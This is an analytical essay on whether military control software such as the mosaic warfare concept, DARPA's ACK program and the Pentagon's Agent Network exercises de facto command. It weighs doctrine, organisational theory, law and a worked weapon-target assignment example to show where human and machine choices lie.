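# Whether machine control of military forces amounts to command

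## What command, control and "de facto" mean

In military doctrine, command is the lawful authority to direct forces, with responsibility for the result. Control, in its working sense, is the structures and processes through which people carry out command and manage risk. Some plans for future forces leave command to people and give control to software, which assembles forces, assigns them to tasks and sequences their actions. One such plan is mosaic warfare, a US concept in which many small units, a lot of them uncrewed, combine and recombine during an operation with a program's help. Such a program might end up making the choices that define command. It would then command de facto, meaning that it would do in practice what a commander does without holding the formal authority.

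*Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020) describes three wargames that the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a US research institute, ran in a study for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the third game, set in about 2035, a US task force had to degrade an enemy network of radars, air defences and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya. A player acting as commander typed orders into a text interface, specifying each task's nature, context, priority, timing and location, and the risk the commander would tolerate. The program returned three courses of action. Each was a complete plan for all the tasks in that turn, which covered several hours, and specified the units, the communications links among them and the tactics. The commander could choose one of the three or change the orders and run the program again, but the rules did not allow the commander to write a plan. The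 program was a simplified stand-in because no working system existed.

The player decided what to attack, with what priority and at what risk. The program chose which units would go, in what combination and, at least by implication, how they would fight. Whether the player alone commanded depends partly on what happens in such exchanges and partly on how one defines command.

Clark and colleagues propose "human command and machine control". The commander works out an overall approach from the superior's intent, writes the task orders and chooses which units the program may use. The program, their "machine-enabled control system", matches units to tasks and proposes the plans. They want to combine human flexibility and creative insight with machine speed and scale, so that the commander can concentrate on operational art (the design of a campaign) rather than the mechanics of employing forces.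 Their system would use narrow AI, built for a particular function. A system that determined what tasks to do, generated its own task orders and then approved the plan would be what they call general AI. Command thus consists of choosing the tasks, writing the orders and approving the plan, while the choice of forces and tactics is part of machine control. They also expect the machine's role to grow. The software would start as decision support and, as users gained confidence in it, could later manage execution and pass orders to units itself.

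### Command and control in doctrine

The U.S. Air Force doctrine publication *Command and Control* describes both command and control as "authorities and responsibilities entrusted to a commander". Command is, in general, the authority and responsibility to lead an organization so that it accomplishes a mission. Control is a separate authority and responsibility held by the same commander, rather than a layer of machinery beneath command.

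Australian doctrine is similar and more explicit. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Australian Defence Force's 2024 publication on command, which lists five elements of command. A commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and also makes decisions and leads. Control is a narrower authority over some of what subordinate organisations do, or organisations that normally answer to somebody else, and it carries responsibility for putting orders into effect. NATO's 1988 definition of control, which Curts and Campbell (2006) reproduce in *Rethinking Command & Control*, is nearly identical.

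This makes the phrase "machine control" problematic, because if control is part of a commander's authority, a machine that exercised control in the doctrinal sense would already hold some of that authority. Clark and colleagues plainly mean something narrower, assembling and assigning forces. They can also point to the joint US definition of "command and control" that Curts and Campbell quote from a 1994 dictionary, under which a commander performs these functions through an arrangement of personnel, equipment, communications, facilities and procedures. A planning program fits easily under equipment and procedures. On that reading, the commander exercises control and the software is a tool for doing so. The reply is fair but incomplete, because "equipment" covers both a radio and a program that writes the plan, and whether machine control amounts to command depends on the difference between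 them.

Doctrine is also too inconsistent to be strong evidence of what the terms mean. In *Clarifying Command* (2020), the US Marine officers Friedman and Garard complain that the American military defines command and control in several different ways. The Marine Corps manual, for example, calls command "the exercise of authority" and treats control as feedback about the effects of action. NATO has one commonly agreed definition, which covers only the combined term "command and control", according to *Mapping of C2* (2020) by the NATO C2COE, the alliance's centre of expertise on the subject. That definition dates from June 2017 and appears in a glossary for communications and information systems, and the alliance has not spread it through doctrine. In the United States, joint doctrine has been official advice since January 2019, and the commander's judgment is paramount in all situations,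 according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library*.

In every version of the doctrine, a designated person holds the authority, but that person does not necessarily make the decisions. The Australian list has separate entries for having authority and deciding. A colonel can have the authority and leave the decisions to a trusted deputy. "De facto" command is possible only because authority and decision-making can be separated.

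### Pigeau and McCann's theory

Two Canadian defence scientists, Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, tried to define command without relying on rank or office. They had begun a research programme on the subject in 1993 and found the official definitions circular, because the definition of command used the word control and the definition of control used ideas from the definition of command. Their 2002 article, *Re-conceptualizing Command and Control*, defines command as "the creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish the mission" and control as "those structures and processes devised by command to enable it and to manage risk".

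Control in this sense includes standing procedures, rules of engagement (the directives on when, where and how forces may use force), databases, sensors, weapons, plans, and even the chain of command. These all narrow a problem so that people can work on it efficiently, but they also reduce flexibility, because any fixed procedure rules out alternatives that might have suited the case better. The remaining elements, creativity and will, belong to command. Creativity means solving a problem that no procedure covers. Will means reaching one's own decision and being determined to act on it despite opposition, and it requires both motivation and opportunity.

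Pigeau and McCann then turn the nouns into verbs and list the acts that belong to each.

| Commanding | Controlling |
|---|---|
| Creating new structures and processes when necessary | Monitoring structures and processes already under way |
| Starting and ending control, including setting the conditions for both | Carrying out procedures established beforehand |
| Modifying control structures and processes when the situation demands it | Adjusting procedures in line with plans established beforehand |

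The examples show that rank matters little in this scheme. A soldier who decides when to pull the trigger is commanding, and the same soldier is controlling when correcting aim at the target. If someone else says when to start and stop shooting, that person commands and the shooter controls. A platoon commander who relays the company commander's order unchanged is controlling. Command begins when someone in the chain interprets the order and changes it to suit the situation. A soldier cut off from the group can also command, even with nobody to give orders to.

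People can also decline to command. Pigeau and McCann give the example of workers who work to rule, doing only what the written procedures require. These workers are still creative but have chosen to act as extensions of a control system. On this theory, therefore, the presence of a human at the keyboard does not prove that command is taking place.

The two scientists base all this on what they call their fundamental assumption, that "only humans command". They give three reasons for it: only humans show the innovative and flexible thinking that unexpected operational problems require, accept responsibility for success or failure, and have the dedication and drive that raise performance above satisfactory. The definition includes this assumption in the words "human will".

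Because Pigeau and McCann define command as requiring a human will, no program can command by definition, even if it chooses the targets, writes the orders, approves the plan and revises it under fire. If software took over every act in the left-hand column, they would have to conclude that the force had no command at all. That would hardly reassure someone who worries about machine command, since the same worry could be put in different words. Friedman and Garard similarly call digital processing systems only the means of command and control, which is itself "a human activity".

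The three grounds also differ in kind. The one about responsibility is a moral and legal claim, which better software would not affect. The one about innovative thinking is a claim made in 2002 about what machines can do, and the mosaic proposal already gives some reason to doubt it. Clark and colleagues expect their control system to search combinations of units and tactics exhaustively and to find approaches that a human staff would not normally consider. One could object that novelty from exhaustive search is not creativity, since the program only works through possibilities that its inputs define. That may be right, but anyone who makes this objection must then say what a staff officer adds when the officer and the program arrive at the same unusual plan. The 2002 definitions provide no answer except that the officer is human.

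Without the assumption, the program's work in the wargame seems to fit both columns of the table. Pigeau and McCann name plans among the structures and processes that commanding creates, so producing three new plans looks like the first act in the commanding column. But the program produced them by following a matching procedure that its designers had written in advance, and carrying out an established procedure is controlling. Both descriptions are true at different levels, since the plans were new but the code that produced them ran as written. Pigeau and McCann lean toward the second description when they remark that algorithms do not set their own initial conditions and that a person at some point put in the creative effort. If that is right, though, some of the creativity in the plans belongs to the software's designers, who are not in the chain of command.

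In the other rows, the human does more of the commanding. Picking a plan starts an operation, and starting control is an act of command. So is setting the conditions under which units must report back, which the mosaic concept leaves to the commander's task orders. The players also changed their orders and ran the program again when they rejected its proposals. Changes made during an operation are harder to classify. Mosaic forces are supposed to recombine during a task, and whether that counts as adjusting according to an established plan or as changing the plan because the situation demanded it will depend on how much the plan provided for. The table identifies the acts to examine, but it does not settle whether the software commands or controls.

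### Formal and real authority

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior can have the first while a subordinate has the second. In the paper's model, the two face several possible projects and do not know at the outset which are good. Each can put effort into finding out. Some projects are bad enough that picking blindly is worse than doing nothing. A superior who learns the payoffs picks the project she prefers, and so has both kinds of authority. If only the subordinate learns them, the superior does best to accept the subordinate's proposal, provided that the two want sufficiently similar things. She can still overrule it but has no reason to, because she knows of no better option.

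Real authority thus goes to whoever has the information. Aghion and Tirole listed an overloaded superior and an urgent decision among the conditions that shift it toward subordinates. Both would be common in a mosaic force, which multiplies the number of units to direct and aims to decide faster than the enemy.

The model needs some adjustment to apply to software. Unlike the subordinate it describes, a program has no interests of its own and does not work harder to gather information when the superior interferes less. The equivalent of the subordinate's interests is the objective function, the quantity that the allocation program maximizes or minimizes, which can differ from what the commander wants because somebody specified it badly. The main argument still applies. A commander who cannot evaluate three plans in the time available, and who thinks the program's objective is close enough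 to her own, will sensibly accept one of them while keeping all her formal authority. How often that happens is an empirical question. A commander who knows the ground, or who has a staff checking the plans, regains real authority.

Pigeau and McCann distinguish legal authority, which comes from laws and regulations, from personal authority, which peers and subordinates grant informally to someone whose experience and character they respect. Personal authority differs from de facto command, because a respected commander still has it when she approves every recommendation on her screen.

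### Four readings of "the software commands"

The claim that software commands can mean that it holds authority, that it performs acts that belong to command, that its choices determine the outcome, or that it bears responsibility. Evidence for one of these meanings is often not evidence for another, and some of the disagreement comes from confusing them.

No one seriously defends the claim that software holds authority, if authority means the lawful power to direct forces. Clark and colleagues leave that power with commanders, and under doctrine only commanders can hold it. Pigeau and McCann come closest to an exception. They warn that militaries may "empower" automated systems to take very fast defensive and offensive action, and that such systems would have authority without responsibility. But authority here seems to mean the power to act, not an appointment, and a military can give a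 machine that power by connecting it to weapons. The dispute is about the other three claims.

The table bears on the claim that software performs acts of command, and an eighteenth-century case suggests that this claim is worth considering. Friedman and Garard describe how American commissioners authorised the naval captain John Paul Jones to operate in whatever manner he judged best "for distressing the enemies of the United States". Jones picked the target, the approach and the method, and in April 1778 he raided the English harbour of Whitehaven. He was commanding even though the objective came from above, because commanders ordinarily choose the means to ends that others set. A program that receives a task order and returns the forces and tactics does part of the same job. But when their candles went out, Jones's men had to forage for fire and found tar to feed it, and nobody had listed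 those options for them in advance. An act counts more toward command the less the instructions behind it foresaw, so a program's selection from a defined menu of units counts less than what Jones did.

Whether the software's choices determine the outcome is a causal question, and its answer can differ from the answer to the question about acts. A program might write the whole plan yet have little effect on the outcome because the commander's orders left only one sensible way to do the job. A program that does nothing resembling planning could still have a large effect if it left certain units off the list that the commander sees. The wargames offer some evidence that the players' decisions mattered. In the third game, the mosaic team spread its forces over many risky tasks, then concentrated on the main missile sites with a larger margin of strength, and then spread out again to keep the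 enemy from recovering. The players made these strategic shifts through their orders. The evidence is thin, though, because the program used extremely simplified descriptions of the units and the opposing side followed a script that the referees could adjust. The games also compared a mosaic force with a traditional one, rather than holding the commander's orders constant and changing the program.

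Pigeau and McCann's model adds most on the subject of responsibility. They rate command on competency, authority and responsibility, and hold that the three should stay in balance. Responsibility here includes a willingness to be held accountable and a sense of obligation toward the mission, and they write that automated systems are incapable of accepting it. Hardly anyone would disagree with that, but people do dispute where the responsibility goes. Giving a system the power to act pushes command into the region that Pigeau and McCann call dangerous, with high authority and no acceptance of responsibility. The human commander remains answerable for what the system does, with less authority over it than before, and may slide into what they call ineffectual command. Their example is General Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian commander in Rwanda, who accepted an extremely high level of responsibility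 without the power to act on it. Courts have a test for those who act as commanders without an appointment, but it applies only to people. If the software has real authority over the plan and can answer for nothing, courts have to look for someone to hold responsible among the humans around it, and the person who approved the plan may have known the least about how it was produced.

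## How software composes kill chains and groups forces under commanders

In the mosaic design, a program decides much of a plan before it reaches the commander. Clark and colleagues describe the process in enough detail to show who makes each choice and what that choice rules out.

A destroyer or a strike fighter today carries its own sensors and weapons, along with the people who decide when to fire, so it contains a complete kill chain (the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result). Clark and colleagues would break some of these units into simpler parts. A frigate and several uncrewed boats might replace three destroyers, and a single fighter might direct a group of drones and long-range missiles. A kill chain would then have to link several of these parts. In what they call a kill web, planners can link the parts in different ways before a mission. Mosaic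 forces also change the links during the mission, so a small drone that set out as a sensor may finish as a decoy or a radio relay. Clark and colleagues think commanders and their staffs would struggle to manage so many parts by hand, and this is much of their case for giving the work to software.

### From task order to plan

Suppose a commander has to destroy a missile launcher near a port within three hours and also keep watch on a strait. She has a frigate, a few uncrewed boats and a dozen drones. She types a task order for each job and adds an estimate of the enemy's size and effectiveness. The players in the wargames could also rank the tasks, state a preference for crewed or uncrewed units, and set how much surveillance to include. The commander makes all these choices. The program does not suggest tasks, so if she doesn't think of guarding the road behind the port, no later step will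 correct the omission.

The program then works out which units it can reach. It leaves out units that are too hard to contact or that the tasks do not require, and it keeps the total small enough for one person to manage. The commander chooses which of the remaining units to make available. If jamming has cut off two of her drones, leaving them out is hardly a decision, because no human staff could have used them either. But leaving out a unit because the tasks do not require it is a judgment about the tasks, and she may never learn that the unit was within reach.

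Next the program queries the available units. Each replies with its position, physical characteristics and capabilities for the task, and these replies serve as bids in an auction. Each bid estimates how well the unit could do the job within the limits of the task order. Clark and colleagues judge bids by factors such as distance, speed, material condition, likelihood of success and efficiency. Units can also propose and refine tactics. A frigate captain's doubts about the harbour would affect the bid only if the bid format had a place for them.

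The auction fills tasks in order of priority. The launcher gets the units with the best bids, and the strait gets the best of what is left. The commander influences the result by setting the priorities, but she does not pick the units, and a drone well suited to the strait may already have gone to the launcher. Clark and colleagues compare the process to a ride-hailing app, which sends whichever driver has a suitable car and can arrive soonest. Unlike a driver, though, who can usually turn down a job, a unit in the auction has to take the one it is assigned.

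The full design would also simulate how candidate plans might turn out. A detailed model that takes minutes to run is useless for a decision that takes seconds, so Clark and colleagues suggest machine learning, which could quickly compare a proposed plan with past operations. The people who build and train the model decide what it learns from, and the commander does not see plans that it scores too low. She may also struggle to find out why a plan scored low, because such models' predictions are hard to trace back to the input data. Clark and colleagues therefore want the program to explain its results, for instance with a diagram of the proposed manoeuvre and its kill chains. The enemy might influence the scores too. A later study of mosaic warfare from the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, warns that if algorithms learn to build plans without supervision, an opponent could use feints and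 probes to make bad plans look successful, and the algorithms would learn to favour them.

The commander and her staff then check the proposed courses of action against her strategy and her superiors' guidance, and if none is suitable, she revises the orders. Players in the wargames could not write their own plan. Clark and colleagues consider this an advantage, because commanders who build their own force packages may fall back on habits that an enemy can predict. The design deliberately keeps some of the commander's own ideas out of the plan, or at least makes her express them as changes to the orders.

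Once she chooses, her staff issues the orders, and in a later version the program would do so itself. The units may then recombine without her. If the enemy shoots down the drone tracking the launcher, another can replace it. Units that lose contact can use their own sensors and predictions to estimate what the others are doing. The units report back when they finish, when the task becomes impossible, or when something happens that the commander specified in advance, such as an unexpected enemy force appearing. Her influence during the mission therefore depends partly on how well she predicted which events she would want to hear about.

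### Who answers to whom

The same software would decide which commander each unit reports to. Militaries normally settle command relationships first, then try to build a communications network that supports them. Clark and colleagues think this approach has failed partly because it needs a network that may be impossible to build or afford, especially against an enemy who jams it. They propose "context-centric" command, control and communications, in which command relationships follow whatever communications are available. The program breaks a large force into cells and places each cell under a commander who can stay in contact with its units. It keeps related tasks under one commander, because two commanders with unreliable contact might set conflicting priorities. The programs in different cells share data when they can.

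Some of these commanders would be very junior. The US military already expects subordinates to act on their own initiative when they lose contact with their superiors, a practice it calls mission command. Clark and colleagues object that a junior officer without a planning staff may decide badly or fall back on standard tactics, and they want the program to do the staff's work. So the officer who depends most on the program for a plan may also be in command because the program placed the units under that officer.

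The Hudson Institute study offers a more definite rule, under which command would go to the qualified human operator whose node has the most connections to other nodes (the highest degree). People would still decide who is qualified, but the network would determine which of them commands. A lieutenant on a well-connected boat could take over from a more senior officer whose radios the enemy had jammed, which would give the enemy some influence over who commands its opponents.

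Nobody has tested this part of the design rigorously. The stand-in program in the wargames aligned forces with commanders according to communications, but people made the main divisions. The organisers gave each of three planning cells a third of the mosaic units, and a human command cell divided the missions or the geography among the cells.

US law treats the grouping of forces as a matter of command. Section 164 of title 10 of the U.S. Code sets out the powers of a combatant commander, the senior officer responsible for US forces in a region or for a particular function. Unless the President or the Secretary of Defense directs otherwise, those powers include the "command functions" listed in subsection (c).

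| Command function in section 164(c) | Who would perform it in the mosaic design |
|---|---|
| Giving authoritative direction to subordinate forces | The commander, through task orders; the program might later pass the detailed orders to units |
| Prescribing the chain of command | The program, when it places units in cells |
| Organizing commands and forces | The program forms the cells and proposes force packages; the commander approves the packages |
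| Employing forces | The commander chooses tasks and approves plans; the program proposes units and tactics |
| Assigning command functions to subordinate commanders | People decide who is qualified; connections help to decide who leads |
| Approving certain aspects of administration, support and discipline | People |
| Selecting subordinate commanders and staff, suspending subordinates, convening courts-martial | People |

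The overlap is greatest for the chain of command and the organization of forces. The statute lets the commander organize forces "as he considers necessary", which makes the commander's judgment the standard. A program that regroups units by signal strength applies a different standard, unless the commander has considered and adopted that rule.

A commander could well adopt a rule that selects her successor by communication links. Armed forces have long had orders of succession that settle who takes over when a commander dies or loses contact, and nobody thinks the list itself is in command. But an officer can read such a list before the battle and see who comes next. Under a rule based on links, the commander knows only how her successor will be selected, because the result isn't fixed until the jamming starts.

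The comparison is limited because section 164 concerns a few very senior officers, and the mosaic cells sit far below them. The section shows which functions Congress regards as command, but it does not make the software unlawful. Under section 163, the Secretary of Defense may also make the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officer, responsible for overseeing the combatant commands, but this "does not confer any command authority on the Chairman". American law therefore already lets someone do work that looks much like command without holding command authority, and a defender of the mosaic design could treat the software the same way. That would settle who holds the authority, which was hardly in dispute, but leave open who organizes the force in practice.

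### The argument from structures

The case that the software does part of a commander's work can be put as a short argument.

1. Creating and changing the structures through which a force acts is an act of command.
2. The control software creates and changes such structures.
3. Therefore, the software performs acts of command.

Two independent sources support the first premise. Pigeau and McCann list the creation of new structures first among commanding acts, and Congress included organizing forces and prescribing the chain of command among the command functions. The second premise seems to describe the program's purpose, since the program builds kill chains, force packages and cells.

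"Structure" covers too much, however. A telephone network creates a new path for every call, and nobody thinks that it commands the callers. Linking a drone's camera to a missile for twenty minutes may be closer to routing a call than to organizing an army, but placing a crew in a cell determines whose orders the crew must obey. Force packages fall somewhere in between, since they may last only a few hours but determine which people go into danger and with what support. The first premise is therefore most plausible for cells and least plausible for individual sensor links, and its plausibility for cells should not be used to support it for sensor links.

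The second premise also has a problem, because human staffs draw up structures too. A staff officer who drafts a plan to reorganize a brigade has not commanded the brigade. The commander exercises command by approving the plan, and section 164 describes the staff's job as assisting the commander. If the program is like the staff, the commander creates the force packages by approving what the program proposes.

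I find no comparable answer for structures that take effect without approval.

The program gives the commander a list of reachable units that she has not approved in advance, and she may be out of contact when it divides her force into cells or when units recombine during a mission. At those points the program's output determines how the force is organized, at least until somebody changes it.

Defenders of the design can still reply that people wrote the auction rule, decided what makes a bid good and specified how to divide a force when contact fails. On Pigeau and McCann's account, carrying out such established procedures is controlling rather than commanding. Similarly, a draft lottery determines who goes to war, but nobody thinks it commands the conscripts, because legislators decided to hold it and abide by the result.

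The comparison with a lottery is only partly fair. Legislators choose a lottery because they want nobody to judge who should go, whereas a commander uses the program to get a judgment about which combination of units would work best. How far the reply succeeds depends on how much the procedure's designers foresaw. If the rule is that a boat losing contact with one named officer reports to another, the people who wrote and adopted the rule made the choice. But nobody chose the particular arrangement if it depends on a trained model's predictions, which radios the enemy has jammed and what forty other units have bid, even though people devised the procedure. The reply attributes part of the act to the designers and part to the commander who adopted the system, but it does not return all of it to the person in command at the time.

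Clark and colleagues draw their own line at a general AI that would choose the tasks, write the orders and approve the plan itself. That line is clear, and the proposed system mostly stays on the permitted side. But it depends less on how general the AI is than on what people allow it to do. People could let a very simple program approve every plan automatically after thirty seconds, or require a very capable one to wait for a human signature.

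The boundary is also too strict if it is meant to mark where command begins. A company commander usually receives tasks from a battalion commander, who may also have to approve the company's plan, but the company commander still commands. If command required setting one's own tasks and approving one's own plans, most officers would not be commanding. The boundary marks something like independent command, and a program could fall well short of that while doing much of what a subordinate commander does.

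Whether the program is setting a task also depends on the level. The commander in the example ordered the destruction of a launcher. To do this, the program may need one drone to watch a road and another to relay messages. To her, these are details of the plan, but for the drones they are tasks, and the program set them. Clark and colleagues also write that units could "recompose to conduct a new task". If the commander orders the new task, their boundary holds. If the program infers it from the situation, the program has taken over one of the three functions they assign to general AI. Their definition, which requires all three, does not settle such a case.

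### Machines directing human troops

Clark and colleagues include infantry squads, destroyers and tankers, as well as drones, among the units that might receive tasks in the auction, so the program would assign some tasks to people. The philosophers Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, argue that such arrangements will become common. The military analyst Paul Scharre had popularised the "centaur", a team in which humans direct machines, as a centaur has a human head on a horse's body. Sparrow and Henschke expect many teams to resemble the minotaur instead, with a machine as the head and humans as the body.

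Their first reason, a technical one, is that software has advanced faster at planning and sorting information than robots have at moving through mud or handling objects. Loading ammunition, clearing a building and repairing an engine still need people, while programs can increasingly identify and rank targets. So it is often easier to replace the person who makes the decisions than the person who does the physical work. Their civilian examples are Amazon's warehouses, where software directs workers to the items they need to collect, and long-haul trucking, where it assigns routes and monitors driving.

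Sparrow and Henschke also expect militaries to have moral reasons to move in this direction. If a program can identify targets faster and prevent troops from firing on their own side, commanders who owe their soldiers protection from needless risk may feel obliged to use it. Its advice could then gain authority even if no one appoints the program to a position of command. Once a program has a better view of the battlefield than any soldier, ignoring it endangers the whole squad, and the two predict that its advice will eventually acquire the "psychological, or even normative and institutional, force of orders".

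Sparrow and Henschke present Scharre as arguing that people and machines together will usually outperform either alone, because machines still struggle with unexpected situations and moral judgment. His model is a US gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. It can engage targets without supervision, but doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that this system is already a minotaur, since the operator is unlikely to contradict it. They also reply that context often makes the problem of moral judgment easier. In some engagements every enemy submarine or tank may be a legitimate target, and existing software can tell these from civilian objects.

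Sparrow and Henschke's inference from compliance to command is questionable. A captain who always follows the storm forecast does not take orders from it, because she is using it to pursue her own goal of keeping the ship afloat. Sparrow and Henschke partly answer this objection, since they imagine programs that set goals for soldiers as well as informing them. But their argument then depends mainly on who sets the goals, and high compliance alone proves less than they suggest. The warehouse example has a similar weakness. The software directs people minute by minute, but managers chose the business's aims and can change the system. Defenders of human command say much the same about the mosaic commander.

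Sparrow and Henschke concede much of this. They call the contrast between centaurs and minotaurs overdrawn and accept that the label depends on where one draws the boundary of the team. A squad led by an AI is a minotaur, but the same squad plus the human officer above the AI may be a centaur. They still maintain that some people would effectively be under a machine's command even if the machine were under a human's. That seems right for the squad. It also fits the mosaic design better than the claim that either the human or the software commands the whole force, because a chain of command normally contains several commanders at once.

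Sparrow and Henschke then ask whether it would be wrong for a machine to send people into battle. One objection, from Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy, is that we must never treat people merely as means, and a machine cannot show them the respect this requires. Another, from republican political theory, is that people are unfree when they live under arbitrary power, and a machine's power might always be arbitrary because it cannot exchange reasons with them. They find merit in both objections but note that human generals also use soldiers for larger purposes and do not always justify their orders. They still have an intuition that something is wrong with giving machines authority to send people to their deaths, but they see a strong practical case for doing it if it wins battles and saves soldiers.

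Their article is a forecast based mainly on evidence from civilian workplaces and technology trends. In 2023, they thought an AI equivalent of a general was not yet feasible and would require much better simulations of real operations. Public accounts of military programs describe more modest systems.

### What militaries have built by late 2026

The program most similar to the mosaic control system is DARPA's Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs (ACK). DARPA's *ACK* describes a decision aid that helps commanders find and assign sensors, weapons and supporting units across the military services. The aid uses methods adapted from e-commerce, with commanders as consumers, the owners of units as suppliers, and a "virtual liaison" service between them. Tim Grayson, who directed the DARPA office responsible, spoke in June 2020 of finding a capability "good enough" for the job, according to C4ISRNET's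 *A weapon system raises its hand if available under DARPA program* (2020).

DARPA wanted the marketplace to solve an organizational problem as well as a technical one. Each service has its own authorities and missions, so the loss from lending a unit to someone else's mission is hard to compare with the benefit. Software that assigns values to both is weighing one commander's needs against another's, which is ordinarily a job for their common superior. Suppliers can also protect secret capabilities by offering an effect without revealing how they will achieve it. The commander may therefore choose an option whose method she cannot inspect. Secrecy already causes this problem among human staffs, but the marketplace would make it routine.

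The US Air Force used ACK in a demonstration in late August and early September 2020, with live aircraft, ships and air defence batteries. In one scenario, an air commander had to stop incoming cruise missiles. The software analysed thousands of options and recommended units for the kill chain and a command-and-control "play", according to the program's manager in DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020). After the commander made a selection, the software sent the play to other systems, which used automated messages to scramble fighters and intercept the missiles. A person made the selection, but software passed on the instructions. Clark and colleagues had expected human staffs to do that for a while before software took over. The account is DARPA's own, and a staged demonstration shows little about how the system would perform against an enemy trying to disrupt it.

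The next year, the defence company BAE Systems received $6.5 million for a second phase of work, according to I-Connect007's *DARPA Selected BAE Systems to Advance Autonomy Software for Multi-Domain Mission Planning* (2021). In the first phase, the company had demonstrated its software updating a plan. It called the planning "semi-autonomous".

The Pentagon's plans for 2026 are broader. The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, listed seven leading projects in its January AI strategy. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Defense One (2026), reporting on the strategy, described agents as AI models that can complete specific tasks autonomously. The quoted phrase covers nearly the whole mosaic process, from designing a campaign to carrying out the strike,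 but leaves open how much the agents would do at each stage.

Officials launched the project on June 25. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, the department's AI office leads it with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and the southern part of the Americas, and its first uses are in military decision-making and predictive targeting. The agents are to analyse operational data and recommend courses of action while people supervise. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders structured options within seconds.

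The department's assurance about human control covers only targeting. Its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, promised to keep human judgment at the centre of "every targeting decision". A program could leave every target to a human and still determine which units are available, how they combine and whose orders they follow. The argument from structures rests on those choices. The announcements do not show that Agent Network will make them, but Stanley's promise would not prevent it from doing so.

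Companies describe more ambitious systems. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) was written for Scale AI, a contractor developing planning agents under a project called Thunderforge. It describes agents that would run thousands of simulations overnight to test courses of action, and "living plans" that would repair themselves as the battlefield changes. A plan that repaired itself without human approval would be recomposition in the mosaic sense. But Scale AI sells such systems, and the article describes what the agents "will be designed" to do.

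The Army's cyber force has made some progress toward using agents routinely. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that it had mapped out an entire cyber protection team of agents, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). For each task, his staff ask whether an agent may act alone or a person should check the work. Eubank said that a human was still in the loop for all of it, and that the command would give the agents more autonomy as they proved themselves. Cyber operations differ from moving ships and soldiers, but Clark and colleagues predicted the same sequence for their control system, with advice first and execution later. In Eubank's account, people in the headquarters still decide when an agent moves from advising to executing.

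## How software allocates forces and orders actions in time

The auction in the mosaic design is one way to decide which units go where. Operations researchers have studied a simpler form of that decision, the weapon-target assignment problem, for decades. The problem can be written in one line and a small case can be worked by hand, which makes it easier to see who supplies each part of the answer.

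### The assignment problem

A force has a limited stock of weapons and a list of targets that matter to different degrees. The problem is to find the assignment that leaves the enemy with the least value:

$$\text{minimize} \quad \sum_j V_j \prod_i (1 - p_{ij})^{x_{ij}} \qquad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j x_{ij} \le W_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

Here $j$ labels the targets and $i$ the types of weapon. Target $j$ has value $V_j$, and one weapon of type $i$ has a chance $p_{ij}$ of destroying it. There are $W_i$ weapons of type $i$, and the whole number $x_{ij}$ is how many of them go to target $j$. The chance that all of those weapons fail is $(1 - p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$. Multiplying these chances over the weapon types gives the chance that the target survives. Multiplying that result by the target's value and adding up over all targets gives the total value expected to survive. A "weapon" can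 be a missile, a drone or any other unit with an estimated chance of success.

Suppose four drones can attack a radar worth 10 points, a missile battery worth 8 and a command post worth 3, and each drone has a 0.5 chance of destroying its target. The first drone sent to the radar removes 5 points on average. A second helps only if the first fails, so it adds 2.5, and a third would add 1.25. The gains for the battery are 4, 2 and 1, and the first drone sent to the post gains 1.5. The four largest gains are 5, 4, 2.5 and 2, so the best plan sends two drones to the radar, two to the battery and none to the post. This plan leaves an average of 7.5 of the original 21 points.

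The plan narrowly leaves the post alone. Sending the second drone there instead of to the battery loses 2 points and gains half the post's value, so the plan attacks the post only if its value exceeds 4. If the commander decides that the post matters more and raises its value from 3 to 5, the plan attacks it. A change in a technical estimate can have the same effect as this change in her priorities. If she leaves the value at 3 but the software's estimated chance of success against the post rises to 0.7, a drone sent there gains 2.1 points, and the plan again attacks the post.

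Other inputs can change the plan too. Each row below changes one thing in the original example.

| Change | Drones to radar, battery, post | Likely source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 2, 0 | |
| The post's value rises to 5 | 2, 1, 1 | Commander |
| The chance against the post rises to 0.7 | 2, 1, 1 | Analysts or a trained model |
| The chance against the battery rises to 0.8 | 2, 1, 1 | Analysts or a trained model |
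| Using a drone costs 2.2 points | 2, 1, 0 | Whoever prices the drones |
| Drones attacking the same target all succeed or all fail | 1, 1, 1, with one to spare | Designers of the model |

The change to the battery estimate is easy to miss because it has nothing to do with the post. If one drone will probably destroy the battery, a second adds little there and would do more good elsewhere. The last row concerns the formula's multiplication, which is correct only if the drones fail independently. If a single jammer would stop every drone sent to a target, a second drone adds nothing and the force should spread out. Someone has to decide which assumption is closer to the truth, and a commander is unlikely to know that the question came up.

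If the formula puts no price on drones, it always uses all of them, because every extra drone gains something. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) adds the cost of the weapons fired as a second quantity to minimize. The result is usually a set of plans in which using fewer weapons leaves more value standing, with no single plan best on both measures. In the example, using one, two, three or four drones leaves 16, 12, 9.5 or 7.5 points, respectively. A program can compute these options, but choosing among them requires a judgment about how many drones a radar is worth.

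The formula also needs estimates of the chances of success. In the mosaic design, these could come from trained models that extrapolate from friendly systems to different but broadly similar equipment. For electronic attacks on air defence radars, Clark and colleagues warn that there will be relatively little data, and that it may come from emulated or simulated radars. Unless someone builds uncertainty into the formula, it gives an estimate based on twenty simulated runs the same weight as one based on a thousand real runs.

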